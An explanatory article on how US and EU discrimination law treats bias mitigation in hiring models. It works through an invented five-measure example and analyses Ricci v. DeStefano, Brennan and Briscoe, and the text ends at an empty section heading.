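# Affirmative action law and algorithmic fairness in the US and the EU: when correcting bias counts as unlawful preference

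## Two kinds of discrimination and five ways to change a model

Algorithmic fairness is a field of computer science that studies how a model's results differ between groups and how to reduce those differences. Employers, lenders and public authorities use models to score applicants, and the scores can be lower for one group than for another even when nobody intended it. Many of the remedies researchers have proposed use a *protected attribute*, a characteristic such as race or sex on which discrimination law forbids an organisation to base its decisions. In both the United States and the European Union, an organisation may face a claim because its model produces unequal results, and a claim from other people because it treated applicants differently to even out those results.

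The difficulty is older than machine learning. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven for throwing out a firefighters' promotion exam after white candidates did better on it than others. Hiring and promotion are still the best place to study the problem, because the main US employment statute has specific rules on tests and EU law protects more characteristics at work than in other areas of life.

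### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

That US statute is Title VII, which a federal agency, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), enforces. *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964*, as published by the EEOC, forbids an employer to refuse to hire, dismiss or otherwise discriminate against any individual "because of such individual's race, color, religion, sex, or national origin". Lawyers call a breach of this rule *disparate treatment*, which means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. The rule protects individuals of every group, so a white or male applicant can bring the claim too. It is generally enough that the attribute was a "motivating factor" alongside others, so a model can breach the rule even if race or sex is only one of hundreds of inputs. An employer cannot defend intentional discrimination by showing that the business needed it.

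Employers rarely say that they rejected someone because of race. *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness and machine learning, describes one way courts handle circumstantial evidence. The applicant first shows that she belongs to a protected class, that she was qualified, and that the employer rejected her and then kept the job open or gave it to someone outside the class. The employer must then offer a legitimate reason, and the applicant must prove that this reason is a pretext. If the employer used a scoring model, its reason may be that she scored below the cutoff, and the dispute is then about what went into the score.

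*Disparate impact* requires no such motive. It occurs when a neutral practice falls more heavily on one group and the employer cannot adequately justify it. The Supreme Court read it into Title VII in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high school education or a pass on a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately screened out Black applicants and employees, and neither had much to do with how well people did the work. Lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held the requirements unlawful anyway. Congress wrote the doctrine into the statute in 1991.

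An impact claim now has three steps, which the Justice Department's lawyers lay out in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026):

1. The claimant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. Pointing at an unbalanced workforce is not enough.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with ...". Title VII defines neither phrase.
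3. If the employer manages that, the claimant can still win by showing that another practice would serve the employer equally well with a smaller disparity, and that the employer refuses to adopt it. The usual name for such a practice is a *less discriminatory alternative*.

The requirement of a "particular" practice is hard to apply to machine learning, because the practice could be the whole model, one feature inside it, or the cutoff. The statute partly addresses this by letting a court treat a decision process as one practice if the claimant can show that its elements "are not capable of separation for analysis". A model whose features interact heavily may well meet that description, although an employer may be able to isolate a feature's effect by retraining the model without it.

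Under a separate clause of Title VII, employers do not have to give any group preferential treatment merely because its share of the jobs differs from its share of the population. An employer is therefore liable for a gap only when an unjustified practice produces it.

### The four-fifths rule

Title VII sets no numerical threshold for disparate impact. The usual one comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC (1978) adopted together with the Departments of Labor and Justice and the Civil Service Commission. The test divides each group's selection rate (the share of the group that passes) by the rate of the most successful group. A result below four-fifths, or 0.8, will "generally be regarded" by the federal agencies as evidence of adverse impact, the guidelines' term for disparate impact.

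The rule has exceptions. A gap smaller than the rule's threshold can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer's conduct discouraged one group from applying. A larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers and could be due to chance, or if a special recruiting drive brought in an unusual pool of candidates. The agencies look at the whole selection process first, and usually don't challenge its components if the whole shows no adverse impact.

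A second rule in the guidelines matters at least as much for models. When two procedures are "substantially equally valid" for a purpose, the employer should use the one with less adverse impact. An employer that studies whether a test predicts or measures ability to do the job, which is called a validity study, should look for such alternatives as part of the study.

Courts often cite the guidelines but are not bound by them. In May 2023 the EEOC published *Title VII and AI*, a technical assistance document that explained how to assess adverse impact in selection tools that use AI but had no legal force of its own.

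The federal government is dismantling the guidelines, which the Office of Legal Counsel declared unconstitutional in June 2026. The OPM (2026), the government's personnel office, removed references to them from its regulations. The Department of Labor's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* (2026) withdrew that department's copy, effective 26 October. The EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive version in November, effective January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), though no final rule seems to have appeared by early December. The three-step claim would survive even a completed rescission because it is in the statute, and private claimants and state agencies can still enforce it. The four-fifths figure is therefore best read as a familiar warning sign. Employers and researchers will probably keep using it, since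 nobody has offered an official replacement.

### Which rules bind whom

Title VII covers private employers with at least fifteen employees for twenty or more weeks of the year. It also covers state and local governments when they hire, because its definition of a "person" who can be an employer includes governments and their agencies. It therefore applied to New Haven's fire department.

Government employers also have constitutional duties that private companies do not. The Fourteenth Amendment requires the states to give everyone the equal protection of the laws, and the Supreme Court has recognised a matching duty for the federal government. When a government body adopts a *racial classification*, a rule that distributes benefits or burdens to individuals by race, courts apply *strict scrutiny*, which requires the government to show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

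In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a neutral law does not violate equal protection simply because it affects one race more than another; there must be a discriminatory purpose. The textbook chapter accordingly describes state actors as facing no equivalent of disparate impact doctrine. That is right for constitutional claims, but a city can still face a disparate impact claim as an employer under Title VII. A private firm that wants to adjust its hiring model must comply with Title VII, and a city must also comply with the Constitution. State and local law can add duties for both.

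### The European pair

EU law also has two concepts of discrimination, which resemble the American ones. *Direct discrimination* is less favourable treatment, on a protected ground, than another person receives or would receive in a comparable situation. *Indirect discrimination* occurs when an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice puts members of a protected group at a particular disadvantage without objective justification. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023) warn against equating the EU concepts with the American ones in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*. Direct discrimination will cover more cases than disparate treatment because it requires no moral wrongdoing, while disparate treatment requires discriminatory intent.

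The Court of Justice of the EU introduced the concept of indirect discrimination in *Bilka-Kaufhaus* (1986), where a company excluded part-time workers from its pension scheme. Disproportionately many part-timers were women, so a rule about working hours could amount to sex discrimination. In *Kalliri* (2017) the Court applied the same reasoning to a minimum height of 1.70 metres for police recruits, which didn't mention sex but excluded most women.

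A variable can also be so closely linked to a protected ground that using it counts as direct discrimination. Pregnancy is the standard example, because the Court regards it as inseparable from sex. The classification matters because an employer can justify indirect discrimination far more widely than direct discrimination.

European claimants may use statistics to raise a presumption of discrimination, but they don't have to. Practitioners who ask what value a fairness metric must reach to comply with the law will mostly hear some variation of "it depends", according to Weerts and colleagues.

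The EU rules also reach employers differently from the American ones. Most are in directives, which member states must write into their own law, so a private employer usually follows them as national legislation. National courts can ask the Court of Justice what EU law means and then decide the case themselves. However, the discrimination ban in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights can apply directly between private parties.

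### Why deleting the attribute is not enough

An employer that removes race and sex from its data may still end up with a biased model, because the remaining data can contain *proxies*, variables that are not themselves protected attributes but correlate with one. Suppose a model learns to predict supervisors' ratings from past employees' files. If the women in those files had more career breaks than the men, and people with career breaks received lower ratings, the model will give lower scores to people with career breaks, including many women, even though it has no data on sex. Several weak proxies combined can substitute for the missing data quite well. Removing every proxy is rarely practical, since a variable may correlate with sex and also predict good work.

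An employer that bases new recruits' pay on their past salaries can perpetuate the gender pay gap. Weerts and colleagues suggest that this could be indirect discrimination.

The outcome that the model learns to predict can also be biased. If managers used to give group B lower ratings than its members' work deserved, the "correct answers" in the training data are wrong, and deleting inputs won't correct them. Deleting the attribute everywhere also prevents the employer from measuring the gap, because auditing a model by race or sex requires data on race or sex.

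Researchers have therefore developed *fairness interventions*, which are changes to data, training, scores or cutoffs meant to reduce differences between groups in a model's results. They usually sort these by when the change happens.

Before training, a developer can drop or transform a feature, or give more weight to records from a group that the data represents poorly.

During training, the developer can change what the model tries to achieve. Ordinary training looks for the settings that make prediction error, E, as small as possible. A fairness-aware version minimises

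E + λD

where D measures the gap between the groups' average scores and λ is a number the developer picks. At λ = 0 this is ordinary training. As λ rises, the procedure accepts more error in exchange for a smaller gap. Computing D takes a group label for every training record, but the finished model can score new applicants without one.

After training, the organisation can leave the model as it is and change how it uses the scores, for instance by setting a separate cutoff for each group. To do this, it normally has to know each applicant's group when it makes the decision.

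### One model and five measures

In this invented example, an employer uses a model to score 600 applicants, 400 from group A and 200 from group B. The groups differ by race or sex, but the model does not take group membership as an input. Everyone who scores 70 or more passes to the next stage. That includes 160 people from group A (40%) and 50 from group B (25%).

The ratio is 25 ÷ 40 = 0.625, well below four-fifths. With group A at 40%, group B would need a 32% pass rate to reach 0.8, or 64 passes instead of 50. Chance is a poor explanation for the gap, since 15 percentage points is about 3.6 standard errors in a pool this size.

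The employer considers five measures:

| Measure | Group A passes | Group B passes | Ratio | Use of group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 160 (40%) | 50 (25%) | 0.625 | To measure the gap |
| 1. Drop a feature that adds nothing to prediction, and retrain | 156 (39%) | 66 (33%) | 0.85 | To measure the gap |
| 2. Penalise disparity during training | 152 (38%) | 68 (34%) | 0.89 | In training |
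| 3. Lower group B's cutoff to 65 | 160 (40%) | 70 (35%) | 0.875 | At the decision |
| 4. Take the top 35% of each group | 140 (35%) | 70 (35%) | 1.0 | At the decision |
| 5. Prefer group B when scores tie | Depends on ties | Depends on ties | Depends on ties | At the decision, for tied applicants |

Measure 1 looks the most innocent. It retrains the model to remove the weight on a useless feature, which came from an accidental pattern in the training data and lowered group B's scores. Every applicant then faces the same model and the same cutoff, and a claimant would cite the new model as a less discriminatory alternative. But the employer looked for that feature because it disliked the results by group, and four fewer people in group A pass. Does a change that applies equally to everybody become disparate treatment because of the reason for choosing it? Does it matter whether the employer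 retrains before anyone applies or after 160 people in group A have already passed?

With measure 2, applicants with identical files still get identical scores, regardless of group. But the model would have weighed those files differently if the developer had not used group labels to train it. The legal question is whether anyone is treated worse "because of" race or sex when the label shaped the model but is not used to score applicants. In the EU, the first question is whether the employer may process data on, for example, ethnic origin for this purpose at all.

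Lowering the cutoff for group B (measure 3) lets twenty more people in group B pass, and no one in group A loses a pass. However, an applicant who scores 67 now passes or fails depending on their group, and the employer can't describe the rule without naming the group. Section 703(l) of Title VII, the *score-adjustment ban*, targets a very similar practice. It forbids an employer to alter the results of "employment related tests", or to use different cutoffs for them, on the basis of race, sex or other protected attributes. The ban applies to a hiring model only if the model's output counts as such a test.

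Measure 4 passes the top 35% of each group and keeps the total number of passes at 210, the same as under the original model, so 20 more people pass in group B and 20 fewer in group A. No score changes and there is no official second cutoff, but the lowest passing score is 65 in group B and above 70 in group A. This raises two legal questions. The first is whether ranking people within their group amounts to altering test results. The second is whether a formula that guarantees equal pass rates in advance can be justified as *affirmative action*, the US term for measures that take a protected attribute into account to benefit an under-represented group, or as *positive action*, the EU term for measures that prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to a protected ground.

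Measure 5 matters when more applicants pass than the employer can interview. It changes nothing at the cutoff, because everyone who scores exactly 70 passes anyway. If one interview is left and an applicant from group A and one from group B both scored 81, the applicant from group B gets it. Whole-number scores produce many ties and scores to four decimal places produce almost none, so an employer could enlarge the preference by reporting scores more coarsely. Group membership openly decides the outcome for the tied pair, and the legal question is whether their being equal in every other respect makes that acceptable. A prior question is whether two people with the same model score are equally qualified.

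## What Ricci v. DeStefano decided

*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) sets the rule for an employer that has run a selection procedure, can see the results by race, and must decide whether to use them. New Haven faced that decision in 2004 with exam scores, as the example employer does with model scores. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against the city.

### The exams and the results

New Haven's charter required the city to fill promotions by examination. The Civil Service Board certified a ranked list of the candidates who passed, which stayed valid for two years. The charter's "rule of three" required the city to fill each vacancy from the three highest scorers on the list. With eight vacancies, the city could consider only the top ten candidates.

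New Haven's contract with the firefighters' union required a written exam to count for 60% of a candidate's score and an oral exam for 40%. The city paid a consulting company, Industrial/Organizational Solutions (IOS), $100,000 to develop both exams. IOS interviewed serving officers, rode along with them on duty, and sent most of them questionnaires about what the jobs required. It oversampled minority firefighters so that the exams would not unintentionally favour white candidates.

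Each written exam had 100 multiple-choice questions based on manuals and procedures the fire chief had approved. Candidates got a list of the relevant chapters and three months to study them. In the oral exam, they responded to hypothetical situations, such as commanding the scene of a fire, before a panel of three assessors from outside Connecticut, two of whom were minorities. To keep the written questions secret, the city let nobody in its fire department read them beforehand, which later became an argument against the exams.

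In late 2003, 77 candidates completed the lieutenant exam and 41 the captain exam. These numbers and the pass rates come from the Supreme Court's opinion, and the ratios are calculated from them.

| Exam and group | Sat | Passed | Pass rate | Ratio to white rate | Eligible for immediate promotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant, white | 43 | 25 | 58.1% | 1.00 | 10 |
| Lieutenant, black | 19 | 6 | 31.6% | 0.54 | 0 |
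| Lieutenant, Hispanic | 15 | 3 | 20.0% | 0.34 | 0 |
| Captain, white | 25 | 16 | 64.0% | 1.00 | 7 |
| Captain, black | 8 | 3 | 37.5% | 0.59 | 0 |
| Captain, Hispanic | 8 | 3 | 37.5% | 0.59 | 2 |

Every minority group's pass rate fell well short of the four-fifths rule. But so few people took the captain exam that two more passes would have raised the black pass rate to 62.5%, nearly equal to the white rate. Nobody pursued this point, because the firefighters who sued did not dispute that the gaps were large enough to start a disparate impact claim.

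The ranking hurt minority candidates more than the pass mark did. Six black candidates passed the lieutenant exam, but the highest-ranked came 13th, and only the top ten could be considered for the open posts. The highest-ranked Hispanic candidate came 26th. On the captain exam, the highest-ranked black candidate came 15th, and only the top nine could be considered. Later vacancies would have allowed at least three black candidates to be considered for lieutenant.

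### A tied vote and a lawsuit

The Civil Service Board held five public meetings between January and March 2004. City officials gave the board lists that showed each candidate's race and scores but no names. Some candidates spoke without knowing whether they had passed. Frank Ricci, who has dyslexia, said he had spent more than $1,000 to buy the study materials and pay a neighbour to read them onto tape. Other firefighters said the materials came from New York and didn't fit New Haven's practices.

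Three outside witnesses gave their views on the exams. Christopher Hornick, an industrial psychologist whose firm competed with IOS, thought the 60/40 weighting might explain the gap. He recommended "assessment centres", in which candidates act out situations from the job. But he had not studied the exams in detail. He called them reasonably good and suggested that the board certify the list and change the process for next time. Vincent Lewis, a retired fire captain who had read the lieutenant exam closely and the captain exam less closely, found the questions relevant. Janet Helms, a psychology professor, declined to review the exams and said that any written test would have produced a gap.

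The city's lawyer urged the board to reject the results. With one member recused, the board split 2–2, so the results were not certified. The two members who voted no said the hearings had made them doubt the tests or the testing process. The chairman voted yes because nobody had convinced him that a less discriminatory exam was likely.

Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter, all of whom had passed, sued the city and several officials under Title VII and the Equal Protection Clause. The district court ruled for the city without a trial. The judge reasoned that wanting to avoid a racially unequal result was not an intent to discriminate, and that the city had treated everyone alike because all the candidates took the same test and nobody was promoted. The appeals court adopted that reasoning in a single paragraph, then voted 7–6 against rehearing the case.

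### Why throwing out the results was disparate treatment

The city refused to certify the results because of how minority candidates had performed compared with white candidates. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, reasoned that the city had therefore acted because of race, and that this was disparate treatment unless the city had a defence.

Kennedy then distinguished the city's objective, which was to avoid disparate impact liability, from its conduct, which was to reject a list because too many of the people at the top of it were white. The trial court had looked only at the objective, but in Kennedy's view a benevolent purpose could not change what the city had done to achieve it.

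Much of the case depends on this step, which is open to question. Title VII refers to an *individual's* race, while the city was reacting to a pattern across groups. The city also voided the scores of the black and Hispanic candidates who had passed. Benjamin Vargas, the Hispanic plaintiff, did not lose his chance because he was white. If he lost a promotion because of race, it was the race of the other high scorers. The majority did not discuss his position separately. It was concerned that candidates who had earned a chance at promotion lost it because of the racial make-up of the high scorers as a group.

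The last premise is that both prohibitions bind the employer. When Congress wrote the ban on disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, it made no exception to the older ban on disparate treatment. A court must give effect to both where it can, so Kennedy needed a rule for when the risk of disparate-impact liability excuses disparate treatment.

### Three rejected standards and a borrowed one

The firefighters first proposed that an employer could never take race-based action to avoid disparate impact liability, even if it knew that its test was unlawful. Kennedy rejected this because it ignored Congress's decision in 1991 to write the ban on disparate impact into Title VII.

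As a fallback, the firefighters proposed that an employer must actually be violating the disparate-impact rule before it may take race-based action to comply. Kennedy thought this would bring voluntary compliance to a near standstill, because employers rarely know for certain that a test is unlawful, and one that guessed wrong would be liable for disparate treatment.

The city and the federal government wanted a much looser rule that would require only a good-faith belief that the law required the action. Kennedy objected that employers would then discard lawful and useful exams at the first sign of a racial gap in results, creating a "de facto quota system". He added that an employer could even use disparate impact as a pretext for getting the racial balance it preferred, although Title VII explicitly does not require racial balancing.

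The majority chose a standard between the last two. An employer may intentionally discriminate to avoid or remedy a disparate impact only if it has a *strong basis in evidence* to believe that it would otherwise be liable for that impact. The employer does not need to prove an actual violation, but a good-faith fear of one is not enough.

The phrase comes from constitutional cases about public bodies that used race to make up for past discrimination. In *Wygant v. Jackson Board of Education* (1986), a school district laid off white teachers while keeping minority teachers with less seniority. In *Richmond v. J. A. Croson Co.* (1989), a city reserved a share of its contracting work for minority firms. Kennedy saw the same tension in New Haven between undoing discrimination against one group and not discriminating against members of another. He used the constitutional cases as a guide to Title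 VII, without saying that the statute and the Constitution must impose identical limits.

He also thought the standard fit the rest of Title VII. If an employer may not rescore a test by race, he argued, it also may not take the larger step of scrapping the test for the same reason without strong evidence that the test was deficient. Another clause protects professionally developed ability tests that an employer does not use to discriminate. The candidates had also spent months preparing on terms the city had set.

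A commentary on FindLaw observed that nothing in Title VII's text mandates the standard. The majority built it as a compromise to keep two statutory commands working together, and its meaning depends heavily on how much evidence counts as strong.

### Why New Haven's evidence fell short

The gap in pass rates was enough to begin an impact claim, and Kennedy agreed that it obliged the city to take a hard look at the exams. But the gap alone was "far from a strong basis in evidence" of liability. New Haven also needed strong evidence on a later step of the claim, either that the exams were not job-related or that it was refusing an equally valid alternative with less impact.

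On job-relatedness, the majority relied on IOS's careful analysis of the jobs and its use of approved sources for the questions. Lewis, the only outside witness who had examined the tests in any detail, thought the questions relevant. IOS also reviewed candidates' complaints about particular questions, and it dropped at least one question and gave everybody credit for it. The contract entitled the city to a technical report on the exams, but the city never requested one. Kennedy inferred from this that officials had ignored evidence in the exams' favour.

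The city then pointed to three alternatives.

The first alternative was to weight the written exam at 30% and the oral exam at 70%, which would have let the city consider two black candidates for lieutenant and one for captain. Kennedy found no evidence that this weighting was equally valid or that the existing 60/40 formula was arbitrary. He presumed that the union and the city had negotiated the existing formula for a rational reason. Changing it after the exams might also have violated the ban on adjusting scores.

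The second was *banding*, rounding scores to the nearest whole number and treating candidates with the same rounded score as tied. New Haven had done this in the past. Banding would have made four black candidates and one Hispanic candidate eligible for the open positions. A state court had since ruled that the city charter prohibited the practice, but Kennedy relied instead on the score-adjustment ban. Adopting banding after seeing the results, to make minority scores look higher, would have violated that ban, so the city could not count it as an available alternative.

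The third proposed alternative was Hornick's suggestion of assessment centres. Kennedy dismissed Hornick's remarks as brief, contradictory and partly a sales pitch, and noted that the city later hired him. Ricci himself had told the board that assessment centres would take several years to develop, which indicated that the city could not have used them for the 2003 exams.

The employer in the hiring example starts from a similar position. Its ratio of 0.625 would support an impact claim, but after *Ricci* it could not cancel 210 passes because of that figure alone. Unlike New Haven, it can show that one feature adds nothing to prediction and that a model without the feature has a ratio of 0.85. This is evidence that the old model was not job-related and that an equally valid alternative exists. A court would still have to decide whether this evidence was strong enough and whether cancelling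 the passes was necessary.

Kennedy found no genuine dispute that the city lacked a strong basis in evidence, so he gave the firefighters judgment on their Title VII claim instead of sending the case back for a trial under the new standard. He added that if New Haven certified the results and then faced a disparate impact suit, it would avoid liability because it had a strong basis in evidence for expecting a disparate treatment claim if it had refused. This applies the standard in the opposite direction, to excuse a disparate impact. Kennedy stated this defence in one sentence, and the disparate impact provision does not list it.

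### Ginsburg's dissent

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg argued that the city's action did not need an excuse. Congress had allowed employers to keep a selection method with a disparate impact only if business necessity justifies it, so an employer that drops a method because it reasonably doubts the justification is following the statute. In her view, calling this discrimination "because of" race puts Title VII's ban on disparate treatment in conflict with its ban on disparate impact, though both serve the same purpose.

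This argument is strong because an employer cannot find a disparate impact without looking at results by race. If reacting to those results is presumptively unlawful, the employer risks liability whether it acts or not. New Haven also did not give anyone a preference. No black candidate received a promotion that a white candidate had earned, and every candidate could have competed again. Ginsburg wrote that the firefighters had no vested right to promotion, and their expectation of it was no more legitimate than the test it was based on.

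The majority can reply that the exams' faults alone did not lead New Haven to discard the results. The city had used the 60/40 formula for two decades, and it is hard to believe that it would have thrown out the same exams if the groups had scored alike. Ginsburg would answer that under Title VII the gap triggers the scrutiny, and that an unnecessary requirement is not a Title VII problem if it excludes no group disproportionately.

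Under the standard Justice Ginsburg proposed in dissent, an employer must have *good cause* to believe that its selection method would not survive an examination for business necessity. A gap between racial groups' results would not be enough by itself. She also accepted that if an employer kept rejecting test results, a court could fairly infer that it was seeking racial balance. The majority and the dissent thus both required some evidence against the test itself, but they disagreed about how much.

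Ginsburg thought the majority demanded too much evidence, and more than the cases from which it took its standard. Those cases concerned outright racial preferences, which New Haven had not used. In *Croson*, the Court found no strong basis because Richmond had nothing approaching a threshold case of discrimination, whereas New Haven lost despite having a complete one. Kennedy said an employer need not prove a violation against itself, but Ginsburg found it hard to see the difference, since the employer now needs strong evidence on the same points a claimant would have to prove.

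She also had considerable evidence against the exams:

- The head of the IOS team, Chad Legel, admitted that the exams did not try to measure "command presence", the ability to take charge at a fire, and that an assessment centre would do this better.
- Legel called the expert review that the city's secrecy rule had prevented "very critical".
- In a 1996 survey of municipalities, nearly two-thirds used assessment centres for fire promotions. Those that still used written exams gave them a median weight of 30%, half of New Haven's.
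- Nearby Bridgeport had switched to giving the oral exam more weight, and a representative of black firefighters told the board that minorities had fared better there since.

Legel had testified that the missing technical report would only have summarised the steps IOS took and would not have shown that the exams were valid.

This evidence may not amount to a strong basis, but it is hard to accept that it left nothing for a trial to decide. The Court had just announced a new standard, and it normally lets lower courts apply one first. The majority argued more convincingly for a demanding standard than for deciding the outcome itself.

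Ginsburg considered all this in light of the department's history. In the early 1970s black and Hispanic people were 30% of New Haven's population and 3.6% of its 502 firefighters, and only one of the 107 officers was black. By 2003 they made up nearly half of the firefighters, but one of the 21 captains was black. The majority left out this history, which bears more on the purpose of Title VII than on whether these exams were valid.

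### Alito on the city's motives

Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justices Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas, argued that the city could not keep its victory even under Ginsburg's test. That test requires an employer's stated reason to be both legitimate and the real one, and a jury could find that New Haven's stated reason was not its real reason.

Alito pointed to Boise Kimber, a pastor and political ally of Mayor John DeStefano. Kimber lobbied officials against the results almost as soon as they came out. Four days after the board's first meeting, an aide to the mayor emailed colleagues that the board members were "not against certification yet". The aide told officials not to announce their position but to "deliberate and arrive there". Before the final vote, the mayor had decided to override the board if it certified the results, and his staff had drafted a press release for each outcome.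 Alito wrote that a jury could conclude from this that the city really wanted to please a politically important racial constituency.

Ginsburg replied that the board, which was unelected and politically insulated, had made the decision, not the mayor or Kimber. The two members who voted against certification swore that they had acted only on a good-faith belief that it would break federal law, and the firefighters had not sought to question them under oath. She added that a politician who wants a constituency's approval does not discriminate if he seeks it lawfully. Alito answered that officials could have influenced the board through what they chose to present, and that a mayor ready to overrule the board arguably held the final power.

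The emails do make it harder to believe that the inquiry was open. They justify a trial about motive, which Ginsburg said she would not oppose, but they don't justify giving the firefighters judgment without one. The majority did not rely on the emails, and under its standard the city loses even if every official was sincere.

### What the Court left open

The holding interprets Title VII, so it covers private employers as well as cities. Kennedy limited the holding to intentional discrimination meant to avoid or remedy a disparate impact, and he did not question efforts to design a fair test before anyone takes it.

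The majority did not decide whether New Haven had violated the Equal Protection Clause. It also left open whether a strong basis in evidence would satisfy the Constitution in a later case, and whether a legitimate fear of disparate impact liability could ever justify race-based treatment by a government. A city that meets the *Ricci* standard therefore has a defence under Title VII but could still lose a constitutional challenge. Scalia, in a separate concurrence, questioned whether the disparate impact provisions are themselves constitutional. The Office of Legal Counsel now cites New Haven's predicament as evidence that those provisions push employers into race-based decisions.

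The Court has since dealt with a similar question in voting law. In *Louisiana v. Callais*, decided in April 2026, Louisiana had drawn an additional majority-minority district and defended it as compliance with the Voting Rights Act. The majority accepted that complying with the Act can justify the use of race, according to an explainer on FindLaw, but it held that the Act had not required this district. The ruling leaves the employment question undecided, though it suggests that a government employer would at least have to show that Title VII required what it did.

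The majority also gave no example of evidence that would be strong enough. Under the opinion, a statistical gap plus a rival consultant's criticism is not enough and certainty is not required, but a wide range of evidence between the two is left unresolved.

One possible defence also went unexamined. Title VII protects an employer that relies in good faith on a written EEOC interpretation, and EEOC guidelines from 1979 allowed affirmative action based on an analysis showing actual or potential adverse impact. Ginsburg complained that the city never got the chance to invoke them. Employers can no longer rely on the guidelines for new decisions, because the EEOC voted to rescind them on 29 June 2026, as the employers' association DirectEmployers (2026) reported.

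## Redesigning a selection tool versus discarding its results

An employer that finds a racial gap in its model's results can let those results stand and change the model for later applicants. Most US legal defences of bias mitigation depend on the view that *Ricci* allows this. Kennedy's opinion and the later cases support that view, but they protect the employer less if it changes the model while people are still waiting on the old results.

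### The design-stage passage

Kennedy wrote in the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, that Title VII does not stop an employer from considering, before it gives a test, how to design it "in order to provide a fair opportunity for all individuals, regardless of their race". At that stage, employers may also invite comments on fairness and try to ensure that every group can apply and take part. The new strong-basis standard applies once the employer has set up the process and made its criteria clear.

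Designers do not have to ignore race. The majority counted the consultants' oversampling of minority firefighters in the exams' favour.

Kennedy gave two reasons for protecting results. The first was reliance, since the firefighters had spent time and money preparing for a test on terms the city had announced. The second was an employee's "legitimate expectation not to be judged on the basis of race". If reliance were the only reason, *Ricci* would hardly apply to hiring models, because applicants do not study for a model that scores their files. But an applicant can expect an employer not to judge her by race whether or not she prepared. The second reason also helps explain why timing matters, because an employer that is still designing a test does not know who will pass it and so cannot reject those people because of their race.

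### Backdated seniority for 63 people

The main appellate decisions since *Ricci* come from the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont. The Supreme Court reversed that court in *Ricci*.

*United States v. Brennan* (2011, FindLaw) concerned the custodians who run New York City's school buildings. The federal government sued the city's Board of Education in 1996, alleging that three civil service exams had discriminated against black and Hispanic candidates, and that the board's recruiting had disadvantaged black, Hispanic and Asian people and women. A 1993 survey had found that more than 99% of the permanent custodians were men and 92% were white. In a 1999 settlement, the city agreed to give 63 women and minority workers permanent posts and backdated seniority.

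Seniority affected which custodians could transfer to larger schools, where pay was higher, and which would be laid off first. The incumbents kept their seniority, but other people now ranked ahead of them. A group of incumbents sued for disparate treatment. One of them, Ruben Miranda, a Hispanic man, had passed one of the disputed exams and later lost transfers to people who benefited from the settlement.

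Some beneficiaries defended the awards as affirmative action, for which earlier Title VII cases had set a looser test. The court replied that an affirmative action plan must benefit a whole group and look to the future. An employer that writes new hiring procedures before applying them may be adopting such a plan, even if past discrimination prompted it. But an employer that throws out the results of its existing procedures because of the race or sex of the people who did well is giving benefits to particular individuals, so it has to meet the *Ricci* standard.

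The beneficiaries also argued that *Ricci* applies only when an employer discards exam results and so deprives particular people of particular jobs. The court disagreed, holding that *Ricci* also covers remedies for past disparate impact and benefits other than promotion, and that it protects people whose claim to a benefit is only conditional. The last point matters for hiring models because passing a model's cutoff usually gives an applicant only a chance at an interview.

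The judges then tried to define how much evidence is enough, which the Supreme Court had not done. The employer needs more than speculation or a few scattered remarks, but less than the proof that would win a disparate impact case. Courts should consider only the evidence the employer had when it acted, not evidence it found later. The employer must also have strong evidence that the people it favours would be entitled to a remedy as large as the one it gives them. New York had not investigated whether the 63 were likely victims of discrimination, and some of them had never taken any of the disputed exams.

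The court sent the case back for further proceedings. The Center for Individual Rights, which represented the incumbents, says the government settled instead of producing the evidence.

*Brennan* also ended an older, more permissive rule. In 1984 the same court had let New York State adjust prison officers' promotion scores because the exam showed a racial gap large enough to start a disparate-impact claim. The judges in *Brennan* wrote that this position was no longer tenable after *Ricci*.

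### Keeping the results can lead to a lawsuit too

New Haven certified its exam results after losing in the Supreme Court, and Michael Briscoe, a black firefighter, sued over them. He argued that the 60/40 weighting of the written and oral exams was arbitrary. He said the industry norm was 30/70 and that he could have been promoted under it. He asked to become eligible for promotion to lieutenant, with back pay and seniority, but did not ask to displace any firefighters who had won in *Ricci*.

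The trial court dismissed the suit because Kennedy had predicted one like it and written that the city would avoid liability. The Second Circuit revived it in *Briscoe v. City of New Haven* (2011). Briscoe had not been a party to *Ricci*, and a judgment does not normally bind people who took no part in the case. The court treated Kennedy's prediction as *dicta*, remarks that are unnecessary to a decision and do not bind later courts.

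The court also gave reasons for thinking the prediction wrong. Title VII already provides business necessity as a defence to a disparate-impact claim. It is also hard to see how an employer could assemble strong evidence that a different choice would have been intentional discrimination. The judges sympathised with New Haven, which now had to defend results that the Supreme Court had ordered it to certify. They said the city could have brought every test-taker into the first lawsuit, or used a Title VII procedure that gives outsiders notice and a chance to object. They left other defences open, including delay and the ban on adjusting scores.

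In a footnote to the same opinion, the judges called *Brennan*'s account of the *Ricci* standard extended dicta and declined to endorse it. One of the three *Brennan* judges had made a similar complaint. *Brennan*'s guidance on how much evidence is enough may therefore carry less weight than its distinction between *ex ante* plans and *ex post* benefits, which was central to the holding.

Under *Briscoe*, if the employer in the hiring example kept all 210 passes, group A would have no *Ricci* claim, but people in group B could still challenge the 0.625 ratio. Changing the model for the next round would not remove liability for the last one, though it would stop the number of possible claimants from growing.

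### Replacing an old exam in Buffalo

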